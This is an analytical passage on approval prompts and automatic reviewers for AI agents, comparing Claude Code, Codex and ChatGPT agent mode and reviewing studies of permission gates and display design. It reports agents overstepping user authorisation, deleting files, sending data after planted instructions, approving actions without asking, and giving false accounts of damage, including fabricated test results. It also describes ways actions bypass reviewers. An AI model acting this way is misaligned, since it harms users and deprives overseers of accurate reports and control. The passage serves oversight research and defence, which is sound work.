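Independent researchers found much higher error rates when they deliberately made the user's authorisation unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for infrastructure work. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which targets the user means, how far the effects may spread, or how much risk is acceptable. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a predetermined correct answer.

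Auto mode allowed 81.0 percent of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 36.8 percent of all actions were edits to project files, which bypassed the reviewer. But even on the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer's unsafe approval rate was 70.3 percent and its legitimate approval rate was 68.1 percent, so it barely distinguished dangerous actions from acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think their 81 percent contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they tested a very different workload. They chose requests that a careful colleague would want to clarify, so their figure doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. They also ran the tests no later than early April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the reviewer.

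The unreviewed edits are a more lasting problem. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record a system's state, with an equivalent effect. On requests to clean up leftover files, auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's assumption that version control makes project edits reviewable doesn't hold for files that version control ignores or for edits that take effect before anyone looks at them. *Shall We Approve?* found that permitted file operations in the working directory still skipped the reviewer in version 2.1.288, months later.

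*Ajar* (2026), a study of the privileges that agent defences leave open, shows how much weight the reviewer gives to the user's words. The researchers measured the reviewer's verdicts by putting instructions for particular tool calls in the agent's system prompt. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is broadly consistent with Anthropic's rule that a specific request clears a soft denial. It also means the reviewer may offer little protection to someone who pastes in instructions without understanding them.

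In its announcement, Anthropic reports two outside tests with better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. With all permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the models resisted nearly all of them on their own, leaving few for auto mode's reviewer to block. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent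 of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, Codex's automatic reviewer. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Among flagged real sessions, Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of manual sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, and Anthropic says the gap held at every level it tested.

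If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be more common per session in auto mode, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions involved serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. And if many people, like the Gusto engineer, switch out of auto mode when working on production systems, manual sessions will contain more production-level accidents even if both kinds of review are equally good.

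### How current products combine the triggers

Claude Code and Codex both use rules, a sandbox and an automatic reviewer, but have different defaults. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A project's settings files can't turn on auto mode, so a downloaded repository can't loosen the checks on its own code.

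Codex uses its sandbox boundary to determine which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that makes these approval decisions in the user's place without changing the boundary. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Michael and Roesner tested Codex in May and June 2026 and found that the agent was off by default and that they couldn't enable it for only some tools.

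According to OpenAI's summary, sessions with Auto-review on stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode, and the reviewer approves around 99 percent of the actions it reviews. That approval rate is ambiguous for the same reason as the 97 percent rate among Claude Code's users.

ChatGPT's agent mode gave users the least control of the three. It had no permission settings for its remote browser when Michael and Roesner tested it.

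| | Claude Code | Codex | ChatGPT agent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Automatic review of most shell commands and outside actions | A request to leave the sandbox | No permission setting for browser actions |
| Who decides | A model by default; the user after repeated blocks | The user, or a model if Auto-review is on | The agent itself |
| Actions no automatic reviewer can approve | Matches for explicit ask rules; `rm` or `rmdir` on critical paths; tools that need the user's input | Access to apps through Computer Use | None found by Michael and Roesner |

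The Claude Code entries in the last row come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which also lists a few other actions, such as using connectors to outside services that an organisation has set to "ask". These actions prompt the user even in the mode that bypasses nearly all other checks. If the agent is running unattended, the harness denies them instead. Codex's entry covers the feature that lets it operate other applications. OpenAI still sends approval requests for that feature directly to the user.

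Users can't always tell which trigger applies. Michael and Roesner had set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created one without asking, apparently after reviewing the action automatically. The browser's console showed the label `approvalRequired: false` on the request. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's account of its own software is weak evidence, but the label supports the conclusion that something other than the user had approved the draft.

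The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time couldn't get one. Creating a draft is low-risk, and an automatic reviewer might reasonably permit it. But the misleading label is harmful because someone who believes she will see each action before it happens may connect an account or phrase a request in ways she otherwise wouldn't.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

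The choice of what to ask about can be written as a comparison between the loss a prompt is expected to prevent and the cost of asking:

ask if *p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and *c* is the loss caused by asking. *L* is multiplied by both probabilities because a prompt prevents the loss only when the action is harmful and the reviewer stops it.

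Suppose that a harmful action would cost $10,000 (*L*) and that a prompt costs $0.40 (*c*), or 15 seconds of a developer's time at $96 an hour. A prompt is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the action is harmful, exceeds *c* / (*L* × *d*), where *d* is the probability that the reviewer stops a harmful action. Anthropic's testers stopped 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, which puts the threshold at about 0.024 percent, or 1 action in 4,250. After 50 or more prompts they stopped 5 percent, which raises the threshold to 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,250. A less attentive reviewer justifies fewer prompts because each one prevents less harm.

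A backup changes the result far more. If restoring the deleted logs would take half an hour, *L* falls from $10,000 to about $50, and with *d* at 0.17 the threshold rises to 4.7 percent. The developer should then see a prompt only if the command has at least about a 1 in 20 chance of removing something she needs.

The delay caused by asking also varies. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If it had stopped for approval at 10:15, it would have lost nearly seven hours of working time. For unattended runs, refusing a risky action and letting the agent find another route may waste less time than asking.

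The formula leaves out two drawbacks of prompting. A reviewer may refuse an action she would have wanted, and each prompt may make her less attentive to later ones. To estimate the effect of lost attention, suppose 50 prompts are still to come, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a $10,000 loss, which together put an expected $500 at risk. If the prompts caused the testers' fall from 17 to 5 percent, and the fall was steady over 50 prompts, each prompt lowers *d* by about 0.24 percentage points. One extra prompt early in the session then reduces later protection by $1.20, three times the prompt's direct cost. Including that loss raises the threshold for showing the prompt from 0.024 to about 0.09 percent. The prompts may not have caused the fall, since Anthropic's early and late figures came from different people.

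An automatic reviewer further raises the chance of harm needed to justify a prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only about 5 percent of the ones it missed. If the harness asked a person about every action the reviewer had allowed, the prompt would be worthwhile only where the chance of harm before review was above roughly 0.7 percent, about 30 times the threshold without automatic review. For a possible loss of $1 million, the threshold with automatic review falls to 0.007 percent. This supports keeping prompts for actions that could do exceptional damage, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

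### Placing checks to save time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should pause for the user to check its work so that the whole task takes the least time. The threshold above treats each prompt as a separate decision, as does the earlier expected-utility work they build on. In a long task, however, the best moment for one check depends on when the next one comes.

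They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the later steps. The model estimates the time for each of these stages. For a check after a given step, it adds up:

expected time = time to confirm + (chance that all steps since the last check are correct × time for the rest of the task) + (for each possible first mistake, its chance × time to diagnose, correct, redo and finish)

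A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest total time. In one example, an agent's five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and every stage takes the same time per step. Once the first step has been checked, the best schedule has the user check after steps 2, 3 and 5. Early errors matter more because the agent would have to redo everything built on them.

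Zhou and colleagues then tested these schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late.

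Every trial in that comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, roughly a third of such tasks would finish without one, and the extra checks would only add time to those tasks. The average saving in use would therefore be smaller, and would shrink further with more reliable agents. The experiment also had no condition in which people approved every step, so it doesn't measure how much time the schedule would save someone who now answers constant prompts.

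The model is a poor guide to the log deletion because it accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. A check after the command has run can't bring the files back. The model also assumes that a user who checks will find the mistake, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work. Scheduled checks suit work that an agent can repeat, such as a draft or a shopping basket, but the payment and the deletion are better handled by a prompt before execution.

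### Whether a person is still necessary

Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain part of an agent's security decisions, and give five reasons. Users' prompts are too imprecise to be the standard for judging actions. Resolving some ambiguities requires facts that only the user knows, so even a very capable model can't do it. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that reviews it. Users can state their intent more reliably than a model can infer it. Finally, companies that built their products independently have all kept people involved.

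They also respond to the objection that human review can't scale. They argue that poor human participation should be improved, as happened with browser security warnings. Those warnings once had the same problem, and researchers improved them by simplifying the language, showing them less often and choosing safer defaults.

The results on automatic review weaken part of this argument. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 percent of clearly dangerous commands, so a person's approval isn't a reliable statement of intent. Clicking "yes" to get back to work shows little about whether the user wants the command to run. Wang and colleagues' best example of direct expression is a rule that lets an agent read one directory, which the user writes before the work starts. Their argument supports setting limits in advance more strongly than it supports approving each action.

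Their point about missing information is stronger. Auto mode makes the kind of error they would predict when deciding whether a vague request covers a particular action, and the reviewer in AmPermBench does badly when the user's wishes are unclear. A more capable model might detect the ambiguity more often, but it would still need the user to resolve it. An attack on the reviewer is also a real danger, though less inevitable than they suggest. Anthropic reduces the risk by keeping tool results away from the reviewer, which blocks the most obvious route for planted instructions.

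The argument from industry practice is out of date because two products let a model judge risk and approve actions without the user. Claude Code's auto mode was available by 4 April 2026, when Ji and colleagues submitted their evaluation of it, and OpenAI (2026) had announced Codex Auto-review by 23 April. Wang and colleagues, who dated their survey to April 2026, wrote that no product had adopted risk-adaptive screening, in which low-risk actions run automatically and high-risk ones go to the user.

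On a strict reading, their claim remains true a little longer, because both reviewers usually block a risky action and return it to the agent instead of asking the user. An engineer at Nuro built a prototype closer to their definition. It sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine ones and referred anything sensitive to a person on Slack. He shelved it when auto mode became available.

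For the log deletion, it is useful to ask the developer whether she still needs any of the old logs. She can answer before the agent proposes a command, and the harness can then enforce her answer with a rule.

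## Showing commands, diffs or plain-language explanations

When a harness prompts the user for approval, it can show the command, the changes the command would make, or a plain-language description of it. The choice of format affects which mistakes the user can catch.

### One deletion in three formats

Suppose that the log deletion from the running example would match four files. The prompt could show the raw command:

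`find . -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -delete`

It could show a preview of the files that the command would remove:

```
build/compile.log           310 MB
build/link.log               95 MB
tests/samples/login.log       2 MB
notes/march-outage.log        1 MB
```

Or it could show a sentence: "Deletes old log files from the project to free up disk space."

The raw command shows exactly what the harness will run. A reviewer who knows `find` can check the starting directory, the name pattern and the age limit, and can see that the deletion is permanent. She still can't see which files match. She also needs to know the syntax well, because moving `-delete` before `-name` would make the command try to delete everything under the current directory.

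Longer commands are even harder to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a Codex prompt for replacing one word in one file. The one-line command checks that the file exists, edits it, searches it for the old and new words, and ignores any error from the search. The reviewer has to find the edit, which is the only step that changes anything.

The preview would let someone who has never used a shell notice `march-outage.log`. She could also see that the two build logs take up 405 of the 408 megabytes, so she could free nearly all the space by deleting only those. But she has to know the project, because a file name doesn't show whether anyone still needs the file. If the command matched 4,000 files, the outage log might be on line 3,112, and many reviewers would stop after the first screen. Grouping files by folder shortens the list but hides individual names. A preview can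 also go out of date if another log passes the age limit while the prompt is waiting. The harness can avoid this by deleting only the files it listed instead of running the pattern again.

The usual preview of an edit to a text file is a diff, which shows the lines the edit would add and remove. Reviewers need to be able to read code to check a diff of it, and they can easily miss a bad line in a long diff, just as they can miss a file in a long list. Diffs are also a poor way to show a deletion, because a full diff prints all the removed text, which for the four logs would be 408 megabytes.

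The plain-language explanation takes a few seconds to read and requires no expertise. The reviewer can check whether the purpose fits her request, but not whether the description is accurate or complete. "Old" doesn't give the age limit, and "log files" covers both build output and the record of an outage. The explanation would be no longer if the command matched 4,000 files, so it leaves out more as the action gets larger.

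### Commands that conceal their effects

Someone who knows `find` can at least work out what the log deletion command searches for. Other commands reveal far less, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* documents what can happen when people approve them. The study covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blog posts and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

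To identify causes, the researchers analysed 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, which let the researchers compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. They don't give a rate of agreement in their description of the method, so it is hard to know how much the counts depend on the agent's reading of the reports.

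A report could have more than one cause. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. Those 105 include the 80 cases of automatic approval and the 31 uninformative prompts mentioned earlier, so at least 6 reports involved both. A better display could have directly helped in only those 31 reports. In the other 74, automatic approval meant the user wasn't reading prompts.

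The researchers argue that the two problems are connected, because frequent and uninformative prompts push users to allow everything. That is plausible, but the reports don't measure it. They also don't show how many prompts are uninformative in ordinary use, because users who approve an opaque command won't report it if it causes no harm or if they never discover the damage.

The `python3 setup.py` command, from one of the 31 reports, has simple syntax, so an expert learns little more from it than a beginner does. An accurate explanation, such as "Runs the project's setup script," adds almost nothing. The reviewer would have to read the script and any code it loads, or see what happens when it runs, to learn the command's effects.

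In an even clearer example from *Shall We Approve?*, a user asks an agent to remove build artifacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and its version history because that project's build file defines `clean` differently. A reviewer who sees only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart, so however careful she is, she will either approve the destructive command or block a routine cleanup.

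### Running the command before asking

A harness can find out what an opaque command does by running it where it can't cause lasting damage. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes an earlier Linux tool called `try`, which runs a command on a simulated layer above the real file system, lists the files it changed, and offers to make the changes real.

ShellVis applies the same technique to each line of a script. In one example, a script meant to sort photos into folders by year instead moves each photo to a file named after the year. The display reveals the mistake without changing the real photos. In a qualitative study, all seven participants found ShellVis helpful, and participants reported feeling safer and more confident. However, they were working on scripting tasks, not approving an agent's commands, and feeling safer is not evidence that they caught more mistakes.

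*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees a summary of changed files and can undo the changes. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end of the session. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The prompt shows the file and the operation, such as reading a private key, rather than the command that triggered it.

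The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. It accepted the changes in the other 3, including one where it treated a deployment script's deletion of the source folder as normal. YoloFS still held those changes in staging, where a user could have rejected them.

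However, a script with a fixed policy answered the prompts instead of a user, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have rejected the changes that Claude accepted. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the summaries were far shorter than they would be after a long session.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced user interactions per task from 0.9 with Claude Code alone to 0.4, with almost the same success rate. But for YoloFS, the researchers counted only permission requests and left out the final review of staged changes, where users do much of their work under this design.

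*Shall We Approve?* tests a similar idea with a model as the approver. Its system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with the network disabled, records what the command does, and gives the approver a short report. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, and paired each with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

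Caper allowed a harmful outcome in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 percent for six existing systems, and wrongly blocked 1.0 percent of their safe counterparts. Using predicted effects reduced harm, but only observed effects also reduced wrongful blocking. This is evidence about what information an approver needs, although a person might read the same report less thoroughly than a model does.

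A list of changed files can miss a command's harmful effects. In one recorded run, an agent proposed `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, apparently to check a project's dependencies. The script changed no files, so a file preview would have been empty. Caper's report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to connect to the network, and the approver blocked the command.

Trial runs have limits too. A harness can't preview an email by sending it, so it can only show the exact recipients, text and attachments. A command can also set something up to run later, at the next installation or startup, so a trial run that shows no harmful effects is weak evidence of safety. Under Caper's instructions, the approver should not treat the absence of an observed network or credential effect as proof that a command is safe.

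### Who writes the explanation

An explanation can come from the acting agent, a second model, or software that records or simulates what the command does.

The agent is the best source on why it proposed a command, which the command itself may not show. But its explanation may be wrong or misleading. An agent that has mistaken an outage record for build output will probably repeat the mistake in its explanation, and one that is following instructions planted by an attacker may describe a harmful action as routine.

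*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also examined how agents responded after causing damage. Among the incidents and attacks where the response was known, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. One agent generated fake test results. These figures come from reports of problems, so they don't estimate how often agents misdescribe ordinary commands. Still, Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its automatic reviewer, and a person who relies on the agent's description lacks that protection.

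A second model may avoid some of the agent's mistakes because it doesn't have to start from the agent's conclusions. But if it sees only `python3 setup.py`, it can do little more than guess what the script will do. If it reads the project files to find out, it may encounter the same planted instructions as the agent. Wang and colleagues see this weakness in automatic review. They also cite evidence that models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data. They think such models may suit narrow, structured decisions but not open-ended judgments about arbitrary text.

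Recording software doesn't depend on either model's understanding of the command. It can show that a script deleted a file, but not whether the user wanted the file deleted. Its designers must also choose what to leave out. Caper's reports are about 99 percent smaller than the raw recordings. When a report is still too long, the software groups the files that a command read by folder, then reduces them to counts, and finally summarises the file changes. Any of these steps can remove a detail without anyone intending to mislead the reviewer.

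*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an analysis of oversight and governance in agent harnesses, argues that a human in the loop isn't a meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence. It calls for "an independent basis for judgment." Recorded effects can provide that basis for the facts, and the agent's account is still useful as a claim to check against them. For the log deletion, the agent says the purpose is to free up disk space, but the preview shows that the outage log takes up only one megabyte, which gives the developer a reason to object.

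### When explanations help people catch mistakes

No published experiment appears to have compared what people approve when the same agent actions are shown as commands, diffs and explanations. Hossain and colleagues compared four interfaces, but their experiment focused on the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. The closest evidence on explanations comes from studies of people checking AI answers to other problems.

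*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,626 online workers judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer and stated its confidence, and some participants also saw an explanation. About 100 people completed each version of each task. For the beer reviews, the system was right 84 percent of the time and people working alone were right 82 percent of the time. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted were right 88 percent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

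The overall figure combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious enough for participants to learn to distrust it.

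A reviewer has to accept or reject an agent's proposal, much like an AI recommendation. An explanation that gives only reasons in favour might therefore raise approval rates for both harmless and harmful actions. One possible remedy is to give reasons against the action as well. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found less overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) when they also highlighted evidence for the alternative answer. In the main experiment, however, explaining both answers did not significantly improve accuracy. People preferred explanations written by experts to those from the AI, but the expert explanations didn't significantly improve their decisions either.

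*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations do help in some circumstances. Across five studies, 731 people tried to choose the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was wrong 20 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

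The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which had a 50-by-50 grid, but not noticeably in smaller ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how people weigh the effort of checking the explanation against the effort of solving the maze. In a small maze, the two take about the same effort. In a large one, following a highlighted path is much easier than searching for the exit, so more people check it. Writing out the same path as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right," worked no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace the moves through the maze themselves, which took too much effort.

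Two other results support this account. Overreliance fell when participants could earn 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze. It fell to zero when the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, though only 15 people saw that version and the comparison was exploratory. Making an error obvious may therefore help more than adding information that people have to interpret.

A raw command is like the written list of moves, precise but laborious to trace. A file preview is closer to the highlighted path, especially if it marks the files that don't fit the task. A one-sentence explanation is easy to read but gives the reviewer nothing to trace. The maze explanations also always exposed the AI's mistake, whereas an agent's false explanation of a command can look exactly like a true one.

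### Faster checking and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and run code. In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Of the 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 had the wrong result. One participant believed a log entry that three items had gone into a shopping cart, but the browser showed only two.

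The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39 percent of the incorrect results with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. Each format used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible outline can make a result seem trustworthy while hiding a mistake in one step.

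For the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the existing display and linked each item to evidence in the agent's log. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, half of them wrong. The reported averages for accuracy and confidence make it possible to work out how many answers participants accepted:

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
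| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants found errors about 15 percent faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent only because they no longer rejected two correct answers. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which could make them less likely to check again. The study was small, the uncertainty range for the time saving includes zero, and the increase in confidence is barely statistically significant.

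The checklist layout was easier to use, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that its green ticks may have contributed to participants' false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own log, so it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, also found that participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed a silent defect. Asking reviewers whether a display helps them is therefore a poor way to evaluate it.

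Participants in both studies were judging an agent's work rather than answering approval prompts, and in the final Magentic-UI study they had several minutes for each answer. Someone answering a prompt in the middle of another task would probably spend less time on it and might depend even more on whatever she sees first.

### Summary first, exact action one step away

Layered prompts try to combine the formats by showing a short summary first and keeping the details within easy reach. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted this kind of overview, but they consulted the agent's full log only eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the linked text. Twelve people reviewed three tasks in each format, so most decisions must have depended on the summary and the evidence attached to it.

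Better links encouraged more people to use the log. Every participant in the final study used it at some point, compared with half in the previous study. With the new display, they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, so using the log didn't guarantee that they would find the mistake.

Claude Code uses the opposite order, showing the command first and explaining it on request. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a user can press Ctrl+E in a supported prompt for an explanation of the shell command and its risk. This suits experienced developers, who can read most commands and ask about the unfamiliar ones. It is less helpful when a command looks simple, such as `python3 setup.py`, because the developer has little reason to ask.

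Putting the summary first helps people who can't read shell commands, but it gives the author of the summary more influence over the decision. For that reason, the first layer should contain recorded facts where possible, and the exact action should stay visible if it fits. A layered prompt for the log deletion might look like this:

```
Permanently deletes 4 files (408 MB)
Version control has no copy of these files

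Outside the build folder:
  tests/samples/login.log
  notes/march-outage.log

Agent's stated purpose: free up disk space
Command: find . -name "*.log" -mtime +7 -delete

[Show all files]   [Explain command]
```

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends asking exactly which files a command touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard, whether it is reversible, whether it could expose a credential, and whether a read-only command could provide the same information. This prompt answers the questions about files and reversibility even if the developer doesn't know `find`. It also separates the agent's purpose from the facts the harness has checked.

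The design depends on showing the right exceptions in the first layer. Here, the harness highlights files outside the build folder because build output is usually replaceable. If someone had saved the outage log inside that folder, the summary would omit it, and the developer would see it only if she opened the full list.

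## Showing the user's instruction and the action's history

A prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave out the reason to refuse it. Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a company's supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent then reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

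Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is what the reviewer would expect. If she opened the file, she would see the rows, but she would still have to remember that she asked for only totals.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local from cumulative violations. A local violation is visible in the proposed action, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, so a prompt that highlights the recipient can expose it. A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation, like the one in the invoice case, only by connecting the proposed action to earlier steps.

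The log deletion could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer wants to free up disk space but keep her old logs. The agent moves them to a temporary folder on another drive, and an hour later proposes emptying that folder. The request would look routine, because people often empty temporary folders. Even a preview that lists every file wouldn't show that these are now the only copies.

Agents also exceed the user's authorisation without an attacker. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a way to finish within the user's authorisation and a tempting shortcut outside it. In one example, an agent that only has to draft a follow-up email also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra material. The models that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of their runs,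 mostly by collecting too much data early on. Because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt the models, these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The oversteps were usually avoidable, since 86 percent of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping.

Many harnesses let an agent read files without asking, so the first confirmation prompt may appear only when the agent tries to send an email. By then it is too late to stop the search, but the reviewer can still stop the agent from passing on what it found if they can see where the text came from.

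Checking each step separately can miss violations that arise only when steps are combined. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a calendar task whose rules permitted each disclosure on its own. In 22 of 60 runs, the disclosures together went beyond what the user had consented to.

### Four principles for the display

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval interface around four principles: quote the user's restriction, show the exact action, state the combined consequence, and link each claim to recorded events. A prompt for the invoice case that follows these principles might look like this:

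```
Your instruction: "Send the auditor summary totals only"

Next action:      send a file
Recipient:        external auditor (approved)
Attachment:       report.csv

Combined effect:  report.csv contains individual invoice rows.
                  Sending it would give the auditor those rows.
                  [Event 3: rows selected]  [Event 4: file written]

[Show all events]      [Allow]      [Deny]
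```

Quoting the user's restriction in the prompt means the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. The software behind the prompt needs the restriction too. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that checks each action against the user's instruction, and it caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without the instruction, it caught only 30, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning about sensitive data would therefore be a poor substitute for the specific restriction.

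The harness should store the restriction separately from the conversation, because it can lose a message when it condenses a long conversation. This only works if the user stated a restriction. In the original log example, the developer asked only for disk space and set no rule about outage records. The prompt could quote her request to remind her that she never asked for any logs to be deleted, but it couldn't show her a limit she hadn't stated.

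The description of the exact action has to come from the software that will carry it out. *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that if the agent writes the text, the reviewer approves a description instead of an action. The harness must also check with the reviewer again if any detail changes after she answers. Otherwise, she could approve one attachment and the agent could send another.

The combined consequence connects the pending action to the steps that make it harmful. In the interface that Hossain and colleagues tested, it appears directly above the buttons. It doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with her instruction.

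Their wording for the invoice case begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." That could mislead a reviewer, because a file of summary totals is also built from raw invoice rows. She might reject the very file she had asked for. Stating that the file contains individual rows, as the example above does, would be clearer, but the software would then have to record both that the agent read the rows and what it did with them.

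Links to recorded events let the reviewer check the statement without searching the whole log. Hossain and colleagues add that the display should mark where evidence is missing. *Looks Fine to Me* supports this, concluding that users need help recognising when evidence can't support a conclusion. The checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested used a yellow question mark for requirements whose status was unknown and a red cross for those that the evidence contradicted. "No record of how this file was made" should likewise look different from "this file contains no invoice rows."

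### What the four-interface experiment found

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers evenly among four interfaces, including the conventional prompt, and collected 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps.

| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time |
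|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | Also the user's instruction and all events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

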